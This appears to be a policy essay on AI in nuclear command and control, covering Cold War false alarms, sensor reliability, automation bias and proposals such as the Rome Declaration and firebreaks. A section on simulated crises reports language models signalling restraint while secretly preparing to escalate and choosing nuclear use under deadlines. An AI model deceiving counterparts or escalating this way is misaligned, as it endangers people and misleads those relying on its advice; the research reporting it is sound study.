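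The practical objection is the stronger of the two, but careful drafting could meet it by covering only tools that propose targets or recommend attacks. The legal objection assumes that an officer or a president can assess the tool, which depends on the time available and on how the software presents its results. Politics has mattered more than either objection so far. States were already struggling to reach consensus on the text, and adding another category of software would have made agreement harder. In 2024 the General Assembly also opened a separate discussion of military AI that focuses on uses other than LAWS.

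### Silence about nuclear weapons

No one mentioned nuclear weapons in the opening debate on the characterisation on 31 August, when speakers included the African Group, the Holy See, Sri Lanka, Britain and South Africa. No one raised them in the first reactions to the revised draft three days later either, when Britain and France were among the speakers. Pakistan has said that AI-enabled weapons increase nuclear risks, but it said so in the General Assembly's First Committee.

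France and Pakistan joined a statement that Brazil delivered on 31 August for 39 CCW parties. The statement called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Two nuclear-armed states were therefore willing to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. They probably did not expect those rules to apply to their nuclear forces, since neither had supported even the General Assembly's non-binding resolution on AI in nuclear command.

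Silence on nuclear systems suits both nuclear-armed governments and supporters of a treaty. The governments keep their exemption without having to request or justify it, and treaty supporters avoid giving them another reason to block consensus. As a result, nobody has clarified the status of dual-capable missiles, which the rules might cover.

### What a stand-alone treaty could change

A treaty negotiated outside the CCW need not be limited to conventional weapons. Its drafters could define the weapons it covers by their physical features, regardless of warhead. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. A treaty on autonomous weapons drafted this way would cover a dual-capable missile that selects its own targets, and also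 Poseidon if it can hunt ships.

It would not cover the other three systems unless the drafters also changed the definition of an autonomous weapon. To cover a Perimeter without a crew, they would have to prohibit machines from initiating an attack, even against targets that people had chosen. To cover the classifier and the ranking tool, they would have to add duties for software that informs a decision. Each addition would move the treaty further from the text that governments spent three years negotiating and closer to an agreement on nuclear command.

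A new forum could also draw on a wider range of law. In the preamble of resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN General Assembly affirmed that the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons. The Charter governs self-defence, so a treaty based on it could deal with a system that mistakenly reports an attack. The adopted Geneva text is a poor starting point for such a rule because it focuses on humanitarian law.

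Participation would be the main difficulty. According to a Dutch government briefing, the CCW's 128 parties include all the major military powers, which is not true of some other weapons treaties. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only North Korea is not a party. A treaty on autonomous weapons that included nuclear systems would probably lose the support of France and Pakistan, and perhaps of Belgium, Germany and Italy, which host American nuclear bombs and also joined Brazil's statement. Some opponents of nuclear weapons might also object that such rules legitimise these weapons, as they did to the nuclear clause in 2023.

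A treaty without the nuclear-armed states could still bind some countries that help run their warning systems. Denmark, another signatory of Brazil's statement, hosts an American early-warning radar in Greenland. Canada helps run missile warning through NORAD. If either joined a treaty that required human control over warning software, it would have to ask the United States how the software works or stop taking part. Both governments would probably stay out of the treaty to avoid that choice.

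## What false alarms and experiments show about human approval

The pledges on nuclear weapons rely on a person to make the final decision, and the rules on autonomous weapons don't cover software that only advises that person. Whether the person's approval amounts to control then depends on what they can see besides the software's answer. In several Cold War false alarms, officers had only minutes to decide whether to believe a warning computer. Those computers were rule-based, but officers might have just as little time to judge an AI assessment.

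### The American alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. NORAD's computers automatically sent the same warning to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. There was no attack. The National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), explains that NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated a missile attack, and the simulation had somehow got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that tests had failed to reproduce the fault and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

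Satellite and radar data exposed the 1979 NORAD false alarm. *NORAD False Alarm*, by the White House aide William Odom (1979), forwarded an account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers, so officers there noticed the contradiction within a minute. Senior officers held a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the President, and ruled out an attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time at eight minutes.

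During the alarm, ten fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post, without him on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Brown found the episode reassuring because the system "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". The officers were able to override the computer in this case, but only because they had another source of information. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been more tense.

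Sources disagree about the date of one well-known false alarm from these years. In a memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles, then of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the President when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches, so he did not make the call. The National Security Archive places the story in November 1979. The researcher Pavel Podvig, on his blog Russian Nuclear Forces (2023), connects the three o'clock call with a June 1980 alarm that began at about 2.25 a.m. in Washington.

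*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the 1979 scenario for a real attack. A realistic exercise contains all the sensor readings a real attack would produce, so someone has to look beyond them to recognise it as an exercise.

However, the result would have depended on where the AI system got its data. In 1979 the simulation corrupted the picture that NORAD's computers had processed, but not the direct feeds from the sensors. A program that read both could have flagged the mismatch within seconds, but nothing in the processed picture alone would have revealed the error. The worst arrangement would have been to replace the separate feeds with a single AI assessment, because the officers at SAC would then have had nothing to compare it with.

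The remedy at the time was a separate test centre rather than better judgement by people or computers. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, states that the $16 million centre allowed NORAD to stop testing software on the live system.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

Seven months later, officers reacted to a false warning even though the sensor data in front of them contradicted it. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. SAC's display showed two incoming missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200.

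*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate investigation by Hart and Goldwater (1980), reports that SAC staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty officer still ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines, because his instructions required it on any indication of an attack. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts saw different numbers. Yet officers took about half an hour to close the incident, and they escalated to a threat assessment conference before doing so. On 6 June, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers came back and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again.

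Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked, because people evaluated the warning correctly and prevented "any irrevocable reaction". Podvig draws the opposite lesson in Russian Nuclear Forces, writing that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". He finds it telling that operators gave so much weight to a display of random numbers even though they could see the sensor data. If the display had been a sophisticated AI assessment, he adds, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the program reached its answer.

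The record supports both conclusions. Nobody came close to launching a weapon, and crews can shut down engines as easily as they start them. But the officers had unusually good reasons to distrust the display, and they still followed the checklist. A mistaken machine-learning program might well show a plausible attack, with the same number of missiles on every screen, instead of the nonsense the chip produced.

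Even reversible steps can be dangerous if an adversary sees them. When journalists asked whether an American alert might alarm Soviet duty officers and start a chain reaction, an unnamed US defence official would not rule it out.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that monitored the satellites watching American missile bases. The computer reported that the United States had launched a Minuteman missile, then reported four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The reports came so quickly that the system had already alerted the General Staff automatically. Less than five minutes after the alert began, Petrov decided that it was false. He described the night to David Hoffman in The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling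 In My Gut* (1999).

Petrov's main reason was that he expected a real attack to be massive. He thought nobody would begin a war with only five missiles, which could do little damage. He also knew that the satellite system had been rushed into service and had flaws. He later gave another reason in an interview with the Danish journalist Anna Libak (2004), in *Nuclear War*. He had often watched American test launches on the bunker's monitors, where a rising missile left a bright, funnel-shaped trail, and this time he saw none.

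Ground-based radar, run by a separate command centre, was the independent check, and it showed no attack. But radar cannot detect missiles below the horizon, so it would not have picked up real ones until some minutes after the satellites did. The lack of a radar detection was only weak evidence when Petrov made his decision. The missing trail was a partial check at best, because it bypassed the computer's judgement but apparently still relied on the satellites. Petrov therefore depended heavily on his own idea of how the United States would start a war. He was right, although a small first salvo against Soviet command posts would have looked much the same on his screen.

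Sunlight most likely caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line when the alarm went off. Near the autumn equinox, high clouds above the base could have reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensor. Soviet engineers had chosen the satellite's low viewing angle to keep out background light, but in this rare alignment it had the opposite effect. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite in a very different orbit to watch the same bases, so sunlight could not blind both satellites at once.

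In an earlier post on Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig praises Petrov's decision but doubts the popular claim that it prevented a nuclear war. At least three command centres above Petrov would have assessed the alarm. The Soviet Union also planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory, so on a warning the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command that made its forces ready. If Podvig is right, the policy of waiting for explosions protected the world more than any one officer did. The same policy would protect against a mistaken AI program, whereas a state that plans to launch before the first explosion has only minutes to discover the mistake.

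An AI program might have helped Petrov by tracking the sun's position and warning him that a reflection was possible. Soviet programmers later rewrote the software meant to filter out such reflections, and by 2000 Russia had collected more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena that can look like a launch. Those data would be valuable for training a classifier. But in 1983 the satellites had only just entered service, so a machine-learning program would have been trained on few examples of reflections and might have reported the false launches with high confidence. An officer who had seen such a program give correct answers for years would also have had less reason than Petrov to doubt it.

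### What a second sensor adds

Warning centres evaluate many signals that turn out to be harmless. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences that officers called between January 1979 and June 1980 because a detection might have been a threat to North America. None of the detections was an attack. When attacks are this rare, even a very accurate sensor's alarms will usually be false.

An illustrative calculation shows why. The figures are invented, since the real ones are secret. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way at any given check is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. Over 10 million checks there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms in the other 9,999,000 checks. Of the 10,989 alarms in total, only 990 would be real, or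 about 9%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

A second sensor that is equally accurate and fails for unrelated reasons would confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks but only about 10 of the 9,999 false alarms. When both sensors raise the alarm, an attack is about 99% likely. If the second sensor has the same fault as the first, it repeats all 9,999 false alarms, and the chance of an attack stays at 9%.

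| Evidence | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| No reading yet | 0.01% |
| One alarm | About 9% |
| Two alarms from independent sensors | About 99% |
| Two alarms, the second sharing the first one's fault | About 9% |
| One alarm, while an independent sensor that should see the attack shows nothing | About 0.1% |
| One alarm in a crisis, when an attack already seemed 1% likely | About 91% |

Two sensors can mislead even if they share only some faults. If just a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms come from a fault that also affects the second, two alarms together make an attack about 49% likely, compared with 99% if their false alarms were independent. Two satellites looking at the same clouds from the same angle, or two AI programs trained on the same data, would have this problem.

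An officer who sees only a warning program's conclusion will usually make the same mistake as the program, so the officer's approval adds no information. The officers at SAC in 1979 were a useful check because they could check the satellites and radars directly. A pledge to keep a human in the loop does not guarantee this access, because it does not specify what the human must be able to see.

In the last row of the table, intelligence from analysts or a forecasting program has persuaded a leader that the chance of an attack is 1 in 100. A single alarm from the same sensor then makes an attack about 91% likely. A program that produced this forecast would influence the decision as much as the sensor, even though the program never reported a missile. If the forecast was wrong, an ordinary false alarm would look convincing.

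### Experiments on automation bias

The calculation assumes that people weigh evidence sensibly, but they often trust a machine too much or too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both tendencies in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants identified aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system, described as highly competent or less competent. The experiment measured when participants changed their answers to follow the advice.

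The results depended on how much participants knew about AI. Those with the least experience rejected the machine's advice slightly too often. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. The difficulty of the task, participants' general trust in AI and the description of the adviser also affected the results.

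This is useful evidence about training, since a short introduction to an AI tool might make officers more likely to accept its mistakes. It is weaker evidence about nuclear decisions, because the participants were members of the public and nothing serious depended on their answers. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the public because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and they saw no reason to expect soldiers to differ from the public at this task. But nuclear warning officers work in teams and rehearse their procedures constantly, and the President has advisers.

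Earlier research found that people tend to become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise, which might make a president sceptical of an AI warning. It also found that time pressure makes people rely on machines more. A survey experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger in a nuclear crisis, when a leader faces both high stakes and time pressure.

Accidents with conventional weapons show that trained crews can make the same mistake. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, even though human operators were present. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures. The system's automated tracking and identification went wrong, and military practice encouraged crews to leave it on its automatic settings.

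A more recent survey experiment gives governments a possible reason to want less human control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that Schwartz and Horowitz found in 2025 that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave people less control. A government that wanted to look resolute might therefore advertise its automation, though this would work only if its adversary believed the claim.

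### Language models in simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London has also tested what language models do when they take the place of national leaders. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 crisis games between two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources and the fear of a first strike.

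On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 options, adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's ladder, ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game described them in words, without numbers to show which was more severe. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and told only the side whose action it had changed.

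Over 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. They sometimes signalled restraint while preparing to escalate, and one wrote that its opponent "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. The reluctance to use nuclear weapons that many scholars see in human leaders did not restrain the models, although they rarely launched full-scale strategic attacks. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and under pressure they at most reduced the level of violence.

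Deadlines greatly changed the results. Claude won all its games against other models without a time limit but only 33% with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75%. GPT-5.2 had seemed passive in the open-ended games, but it would use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid losing at a deadline. This may be Payne's most useful finding for anyone who tests decision support software, because a model that gives cautious advice in a trial without a deadline might give very different advice when a president has ten minutes to decide.

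Other studies have had similar results. Payne cites Rivera and colleagues, who found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models on decisions about proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

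None of these games reproduces a real command system. Payne's models played leaders with full authority to launch, and no government is known to be considering giving a model that authority. They had no advisers, no satellite data and no population to protect. Every game produced a winner, and a model trying to win has less reason to compromise than a leader trying to survive. Twenty-one games are also a small sample, with only three between Claude and GPT-5.2 under each time condition. Newer models have since replaced the three tested, and an armed force would probably adapt a model before using it.

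The games are relevant to advice, however. A model that summarises intelligence or drafts options for a leader uses the same ability to reason about opponents that Payne observed. If it tends to interpret ambiguous signals as hostile, that tendency can affect its summaries without anyone noticing. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will receive lists of options that leave out more creative solutions. A leader would still be free to choose, but couldn't ask for a missing option without knowing it was missing. Payne's games could not test this effect because they had no human players, and Horowitz and Kahn's participants did not have to manage a crisis. A test would need to compare decisions made by experienced officials with a model's help to the same decisions made by other officials without it.

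### How AI could improve nuclear decisions

Human judgement is not always better than a machine's. In June 1980 people needed about half an hour to end an alarm that the sensor readings had contradicted from the start. A program that compared every warning with the original readings could have identified the problem in seconds. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* similarly says that AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster. If it did, a leader would need less time to find out whether there was an attack and would have more time to decide what to do.

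Better classification would also make alarms more believable. If an AI program in the illustrative calculation reduced the false alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 and still detected 99% of attacks, the probability of an attack after a single alarm would rise from 9% to about 91%. Operators would have far fewer harmless signals to examine and could give each one more attention.

It is hard to prove that a program is this good. Engineers can test it on thousands of ordinary launches, fires and reflections, but they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, and the test data might not include the rare combination of conditions that fooled the Soviet satellites in 1983. Commanders might also adjust an improved program to miss as few attacks as possible, which would normally cause more false alarms. Su and colleagues note that fear of missing a stealthy, precise strike can push governments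 to adopt AI faster.

AI could also strengthen control over the weapons themselves. Every nuclear-armed state places a high priority on preventing unauthorised access to them, and software might, for example, detect unusual behaviour by someone with access to a storage site. A mistake in this monitoring would be much less dangerous than one in missile warning, because guards could investigate without a deadline.

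The case for AI is strongest when the program checks people and other machines without replacing the evidence they use. NORAD made similar changes after June 1980 without using AI. It added programs to check that each outgoing message matched the original data, and it gave its officers a screen showing those messages, which they had previously been unable to see. New instructions also required SAC's duty officers, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data coming directly from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft.

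## Proposals for an agreement on AI in nuclear command

No government is known to be negotiating a treaty on AI in nuclear command. The detailed proposals come from Nobel laureates, campaign groups and research institutes. Some would ban certain uses of software outright, while others would have military officers do little more than exchange information.

### The Rome Declaration

From 14 to 16 July 2026, more than 200 people met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence near Rome, to discuss AI and nuclear war. According to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026), they included 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations, former heads of state and government, and 20 AI leaders, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They adopted the Rome Declaration, which appears in full in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold*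 (2026).

More than a dozen Nobel laureates signed the document at Rome's city hall on the last day of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) report in *AI for peace*. The signatories included two peace prize winners, former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege. The laureates could not commit any government, and AI company staff did not commit their employers by attending.

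Much of the declaration concerns AI in general or nuclear disarmament, but the participants also say that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. They call for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into "nuclear command, control, and launch systems", to preserve meaningful human control. They also ask nuclear-armed states to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are systematic searches for ways an accident, an intruder or a faulty program could cause a launch.

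The rule about the final decision applies to any automated system, so it would cover a computer that follows fixed instructions, such as Russia's Perimeter if it no longer had a crew. The proposed treaty applies only to AI, but it would cover more steps, because an AI program can be part of a command system without making the final decision.

The participants did not define "reckless". Lawyers usually call someone reckless who knows about a serious risk and takes it without good reason. To apply that test to a defence ministry, other governments would have to show what its officials knew about a secret program. No ministry is likely to describe its own work as reckless, so without a better definition all nine nuclear-armed states could join the treaty without changing what they do.

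Drafters would also have to decide what counts as part of a command system. This passage of the declaration does not mention war planning or intelligence analysis, although a forecast that an attack is likely can make a later false alarm look convincing. Drafters could then define recklessness by task, for example by forbidding AI to authorise a launch or choose targets. Alternatively, they could define it by safeguards, allowing AI to do a task only if people can check its work.

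The two definitions would give different results for a program that merges satellite and radar data into a single assessment for a president. A ban on AI in launch authorisation would not cover it. A definition based on safeguards would treat its use as reckless unless officers could still see the separate sensor readings. The safeguards definition suits the declaration's purpose better, but it depends on what "meaningful human control" requires. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that participants returned to that question repeatedly, partly because AI also affects the information people base their decisions on.

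### Firebreaks

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, proposed more specific rules in a speech to the assembly. The association wants the nuclear-armed states to commit, through coordinated statements or a binding agreement, to keeping human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Kimball considers national policies inadequate because governments can change them. The United States did so when it dropped the word "critical" from its pledge without explanation.

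Kimball also wants these states to build "firebreaks" into their nuclear command systems. These are technical or procedural barriers meant to stop an AI error or action from spreading into nuclear operations. For example, he says AI programs used in early warning should have no physical connection to the systems that can authorise a launch.

Suppose an AI program mistakes sunlight on clouds for five missiles, as the Soviet satellite system did in 1983. If the warning and launch networks were connected, the false alarm could automatically raise the alert level of missile crews or prepare a launch message. With a firebreak, the program runs on computers that have no cable or radio link to the launch network, so an officer has to read its result on a screen and report it through a separate channel. The program can still be wrong, but its error cannot automatically change the alert level or prepare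 a launch message. A hacker who took control of the program could not use it to reach the missiles either.

Even with a physical barrier between systems, an officer who acts on an erroneous display can pass the error from one system to the other, as happened at Strategic Air Command in June 1980. Such a barrier therefore works best when the people on the other side have their own sensor data.

Kimball proposes banning AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or revising them during a war, even if a person approved the result. The ban would cover tools that rank strike options, which rules on autonomous weapons do not cover. However, he would still allow AI in early warning, where a wrong assessment might persuade a leader just as easily as a badly ranked list of options.

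Firebreaks would have drawbacks. The Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, and physical separation would require it to duplicate some equipment or give up some of that integration. A barrier that stops a false order can also delay a real one, the usual conflict in the "always/never" requirement. Governments might agree more easily on barriers around warning software than on those in the communications that carry a president's order.

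Kimball suggests that the nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on these designs. Officers could discuss which functions need a barrier and how crews test it, without handing over any code. Su and colleagues, at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), point to past cooperation on permissive action links, which are coded locks. A government can explain how such a lock works without revealing the combination.

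Kimball also proposes that the nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and how they limit the risks. The group could then consider further restrictions. These steps would go well beyond General Assembly resolution 80/23, which calls for common understandings but leaves governments free to decide what to report and where.

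### The case for abolition

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors' groups that helped to initiate the Rome assembly, wants nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether until they abolish their nuclear weapons. IPPNW's *Nuclear Weapons and AI* calls for a "permanent firewall" between the two technologies and supports the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The federation's account of the assembly on its Peace and Health Blog is titled *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), although disarmament is the last of the declaration's six principles.

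The physicians argue that the world has avoided nuclear war mainly by luck. False alarms occurred before anyone used machine learning, and a person with full control of a weapon can still use it because of anger, fear or bad information. Better software, or better rules about software, can make a mistaken launch less likely, but only abolition can rule it out. On this view, the pledges of human control are misguided because they preserve a leader's ability to start a nuclear war.

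Defenders of nuclear weapons reply that the fear of retaliation has prevented wars between major powers. According to UChicago News, the laureates who met in Chicago in July 2025, a year before the Rome assembly, did not deny that fear had helped to preserve "some stability among nations", but they called permanent dependence on it "a reckless gamble". The disagreement is about how long to rely on deterrence, since a small yearly risk of nuclear war may seem acceptable for ten years but not for several centuries.

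Abolition is not close, and the three largest nuclear powers are modernising their forces, so the physicians' interim demand matters more for the next few years. It is simpler than the Rome treaty because drafters would not have to decide which integration of AI is reckless. They would still have to define AI and the boundary of nuclear command, and a literal ban would include trivial uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of an officer whose word processor suggests how to finish a sentence in a report. Such a ban would also rule out programs that look for faults in other computers.

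### Shared definitions and rules of behaviour

SIPRI's researchers begin with less ambitious goals because they doubt governments will give up a whole class of military technology. They suggest that nuclear-armed states first identify which features of AI systems they consider destabilising, then examine how those features might cause problems in particular command functions. The Conference on Disarmament or the General Assembly's First Committee could start a study and ask every government for its views. Keeping this discussion separate from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons would let officials discuss warning and planning software, which those talks have mostly left aside.

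For the near term, the researchers suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Their ban would include missiles and drones that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so that a government could not evade it by calling a system conventional. They present this as a possible "easily achievable goal", since experts believe nobody operates such a system. It may be harder to achieve, because banning every autonomous system able to carry a nuclear warhead could also take away conventional weapons that armed forces want. The ban would not cover AI used for decision support.

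States that will not limit what AI systems can do could still agree on how to use them. Su and colleagues cite two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for how ships and aircraft act near one another but did not limit their numbers. The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities included a rule against interfering with the other side's command networks in ways that could injure its personnel or damage its equipment. A similar agreement on AI might restrict the use of autonomous vessels near missile submarines, because a government that is confident its submarines are safe can wait before retaliating.

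### Notifications, hotlines and more time

Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the European Leadership Network, thinks governments should adapt existing crisis measures while they discuss a treaty. In the network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), he uses the Vienna Document as a model. Under this agreement from the end of the Cold War, European and North American states exchange military information, announce large exercises in advance and consult when tension rises. An equivalent for AI could begin with voluntary exchanges on how each state applies human control, notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and a procedure for reporting AI incidents.

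The Vienna Document also shows that confidence-building measures do little when a government does not want to reassure others. In February 2022, Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the troops near its border. Russia did not explain and invaded later that month. Such measures help with accidents and misunderstandings, which are the main concern with faulty warning software, but they do not stop a planned attack.

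Gryazin also says human control should mean that leaders deciding on nuclear use know when an assessment comes from AI, can challenge its assumptions and stated level of confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Of all the proposals, this one deals most directly with software that only informs a decision.

A president with ten minutes to decide could easily see a label identifying an assessment as AI-generated. Challenging the assessment would require someone in the emergency conference who understood how the program worked. Whether the president has time to disregard it depends more on nuclear strategy than on software, because a president who intends to launch before enemy warheads land cannot wait for better information.

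For this reason, Gryazin and the laureates want governments to lower alert levels. "De-alerting" means lengthening the time needed to launch, for example by storing warheads away from missiles. This would limit the damage from any false alarm, whether it came from a neural network or a broken chip. Critics object that a government that feared war would rush to put its weapons back on alert, and that its rival might attack before it had finished. Relying more on submarines that can survive a first strike avoids much of this problem, since they don't need to launch at once.

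Governments could start the laureates' fail-safe reviews without any agreement between states. Su and colleagues cite an American review from 2022 and suggest that future reviews examine failures of AI models and threats to information security. Gryazin wants governments to repeat the reviews as the technology changes. Reviewers would check whether someone could corrupt the data, whether responsibility for each step was clear, and whether people could interrupt an automated process. A review can find weaknesses even if its results stay secret, but secret results do not reassure a rival.

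SIPRI's researchers consider a new forum devoted to AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic at present and expect more from bilateral talks and existing groups. Gryazin wants the five NPT nuclear-weapon states to agree on a joint agenda covering AI assessments in warning systems. That group excludes India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" of November 2026 would probably affect nuclear systems only indirectly, because it concerns how companies develop and test advanced AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) does not mention nuclear or military systems.

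### Why inspectors cannot easily check software

Past nuclear treaties limited large objects. New START allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and satellites could watch missile silos and submarine bases between visits. Kimball's separate proposal for a freeze on strategic launchers would work in a similar way. He puts the number of launchers at under 800 each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China, including empty silos, and about 96 for France and Britain together. If one country built 50 more silos, its rivals would probably detect them.

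A program has no visible size or location. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (June 2025), Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, argued that inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code running on it. A government could disguise the code's purpose, or show inspectors one program and install another after they left.

Engineers can partly address the substitution problem by computing a digital fingerprint of the program file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors can then compare the fingerprint on later visits. But they can't use it to detect a second program on a computer in another building. Even with full access to a machine-learning program's file, inspectors may not be able to tell how the program would respond to an unusual signal.

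Human control also depends on staffing, training and orders, so inspectors would have to examine these as well as the computers. The same program could send its assessment to an officer who checks it against a radar, or to one who has been ordered to approve every alert within 30 seconds. Governments would resist such inspections, because a rival that knew how a warning centre distinguishes real attacks from false alarms would have a good idea of how to deceive it.

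Lin concludes that an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable" and that states should not rely on one. He adds that a government would have to value its rivals' restraint more than the useful technology it gave up. Since it could not confirm that restraint, it would have little reason to agree.

The argument is strongest for AI that helps one state destroy another's nuclear forces, which is Lin's main concern. A navy that secretly used AI to find enemy submarines could gain a large advantage over a rival that kept its promise. Cheating by removing people from one's own warning system is less attractive. A state has its own reason to keep them there, because a false alarm could start a war that destroys it too. But a government may still be tempted if it thinks faster retaliation will save its forces.

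States have also signed arms control treaties that nobody could verify. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, yet almost every country has joined it. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. Lin may therefore be too pessimistic about whether governments would sign an unverifiable agreement, but the Soviet violation supports his warning against relying on one.

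### Restraint without an agreement

Lin himself proposes that each government limit its use of AI. He gives six conditions that make a use less risky, and advises officials to consider how many of them a use meets without combining them into a single score. The table applies his conditions to three possible uses.

| Condition | Predicting which missile parts will fail | Classifying possible missile launches | Recommending a nuclear response in a crisis |
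|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Usually | No | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Partly, in analysing satellite images | No close equivalent |
| People have time to review the result | Yes | Minutes at most in an attack | Minutes at most in an attack |
| Engineers can compare results with known facts | Yes | For ordinary launches, but not for a real nuclear attack | No, because it requires judging intentions |
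| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes | Yes, if officers keep the original sensor data | Yes, if leaders keep the prepared options |
| Someone can limit the damage after a failure | Yes | Yes, if an independent sensor exposes the error in time | Not after a launch |

Predictive maintenance meets all the conditions, while a tool that recommends a nuclear response meets at most one. The launch classifier is harder to judge because it meets two of the conditions only if the state keeps independent sensors and lets officers see their data. A government could therefore make the classifier considerably safer without changing its code.

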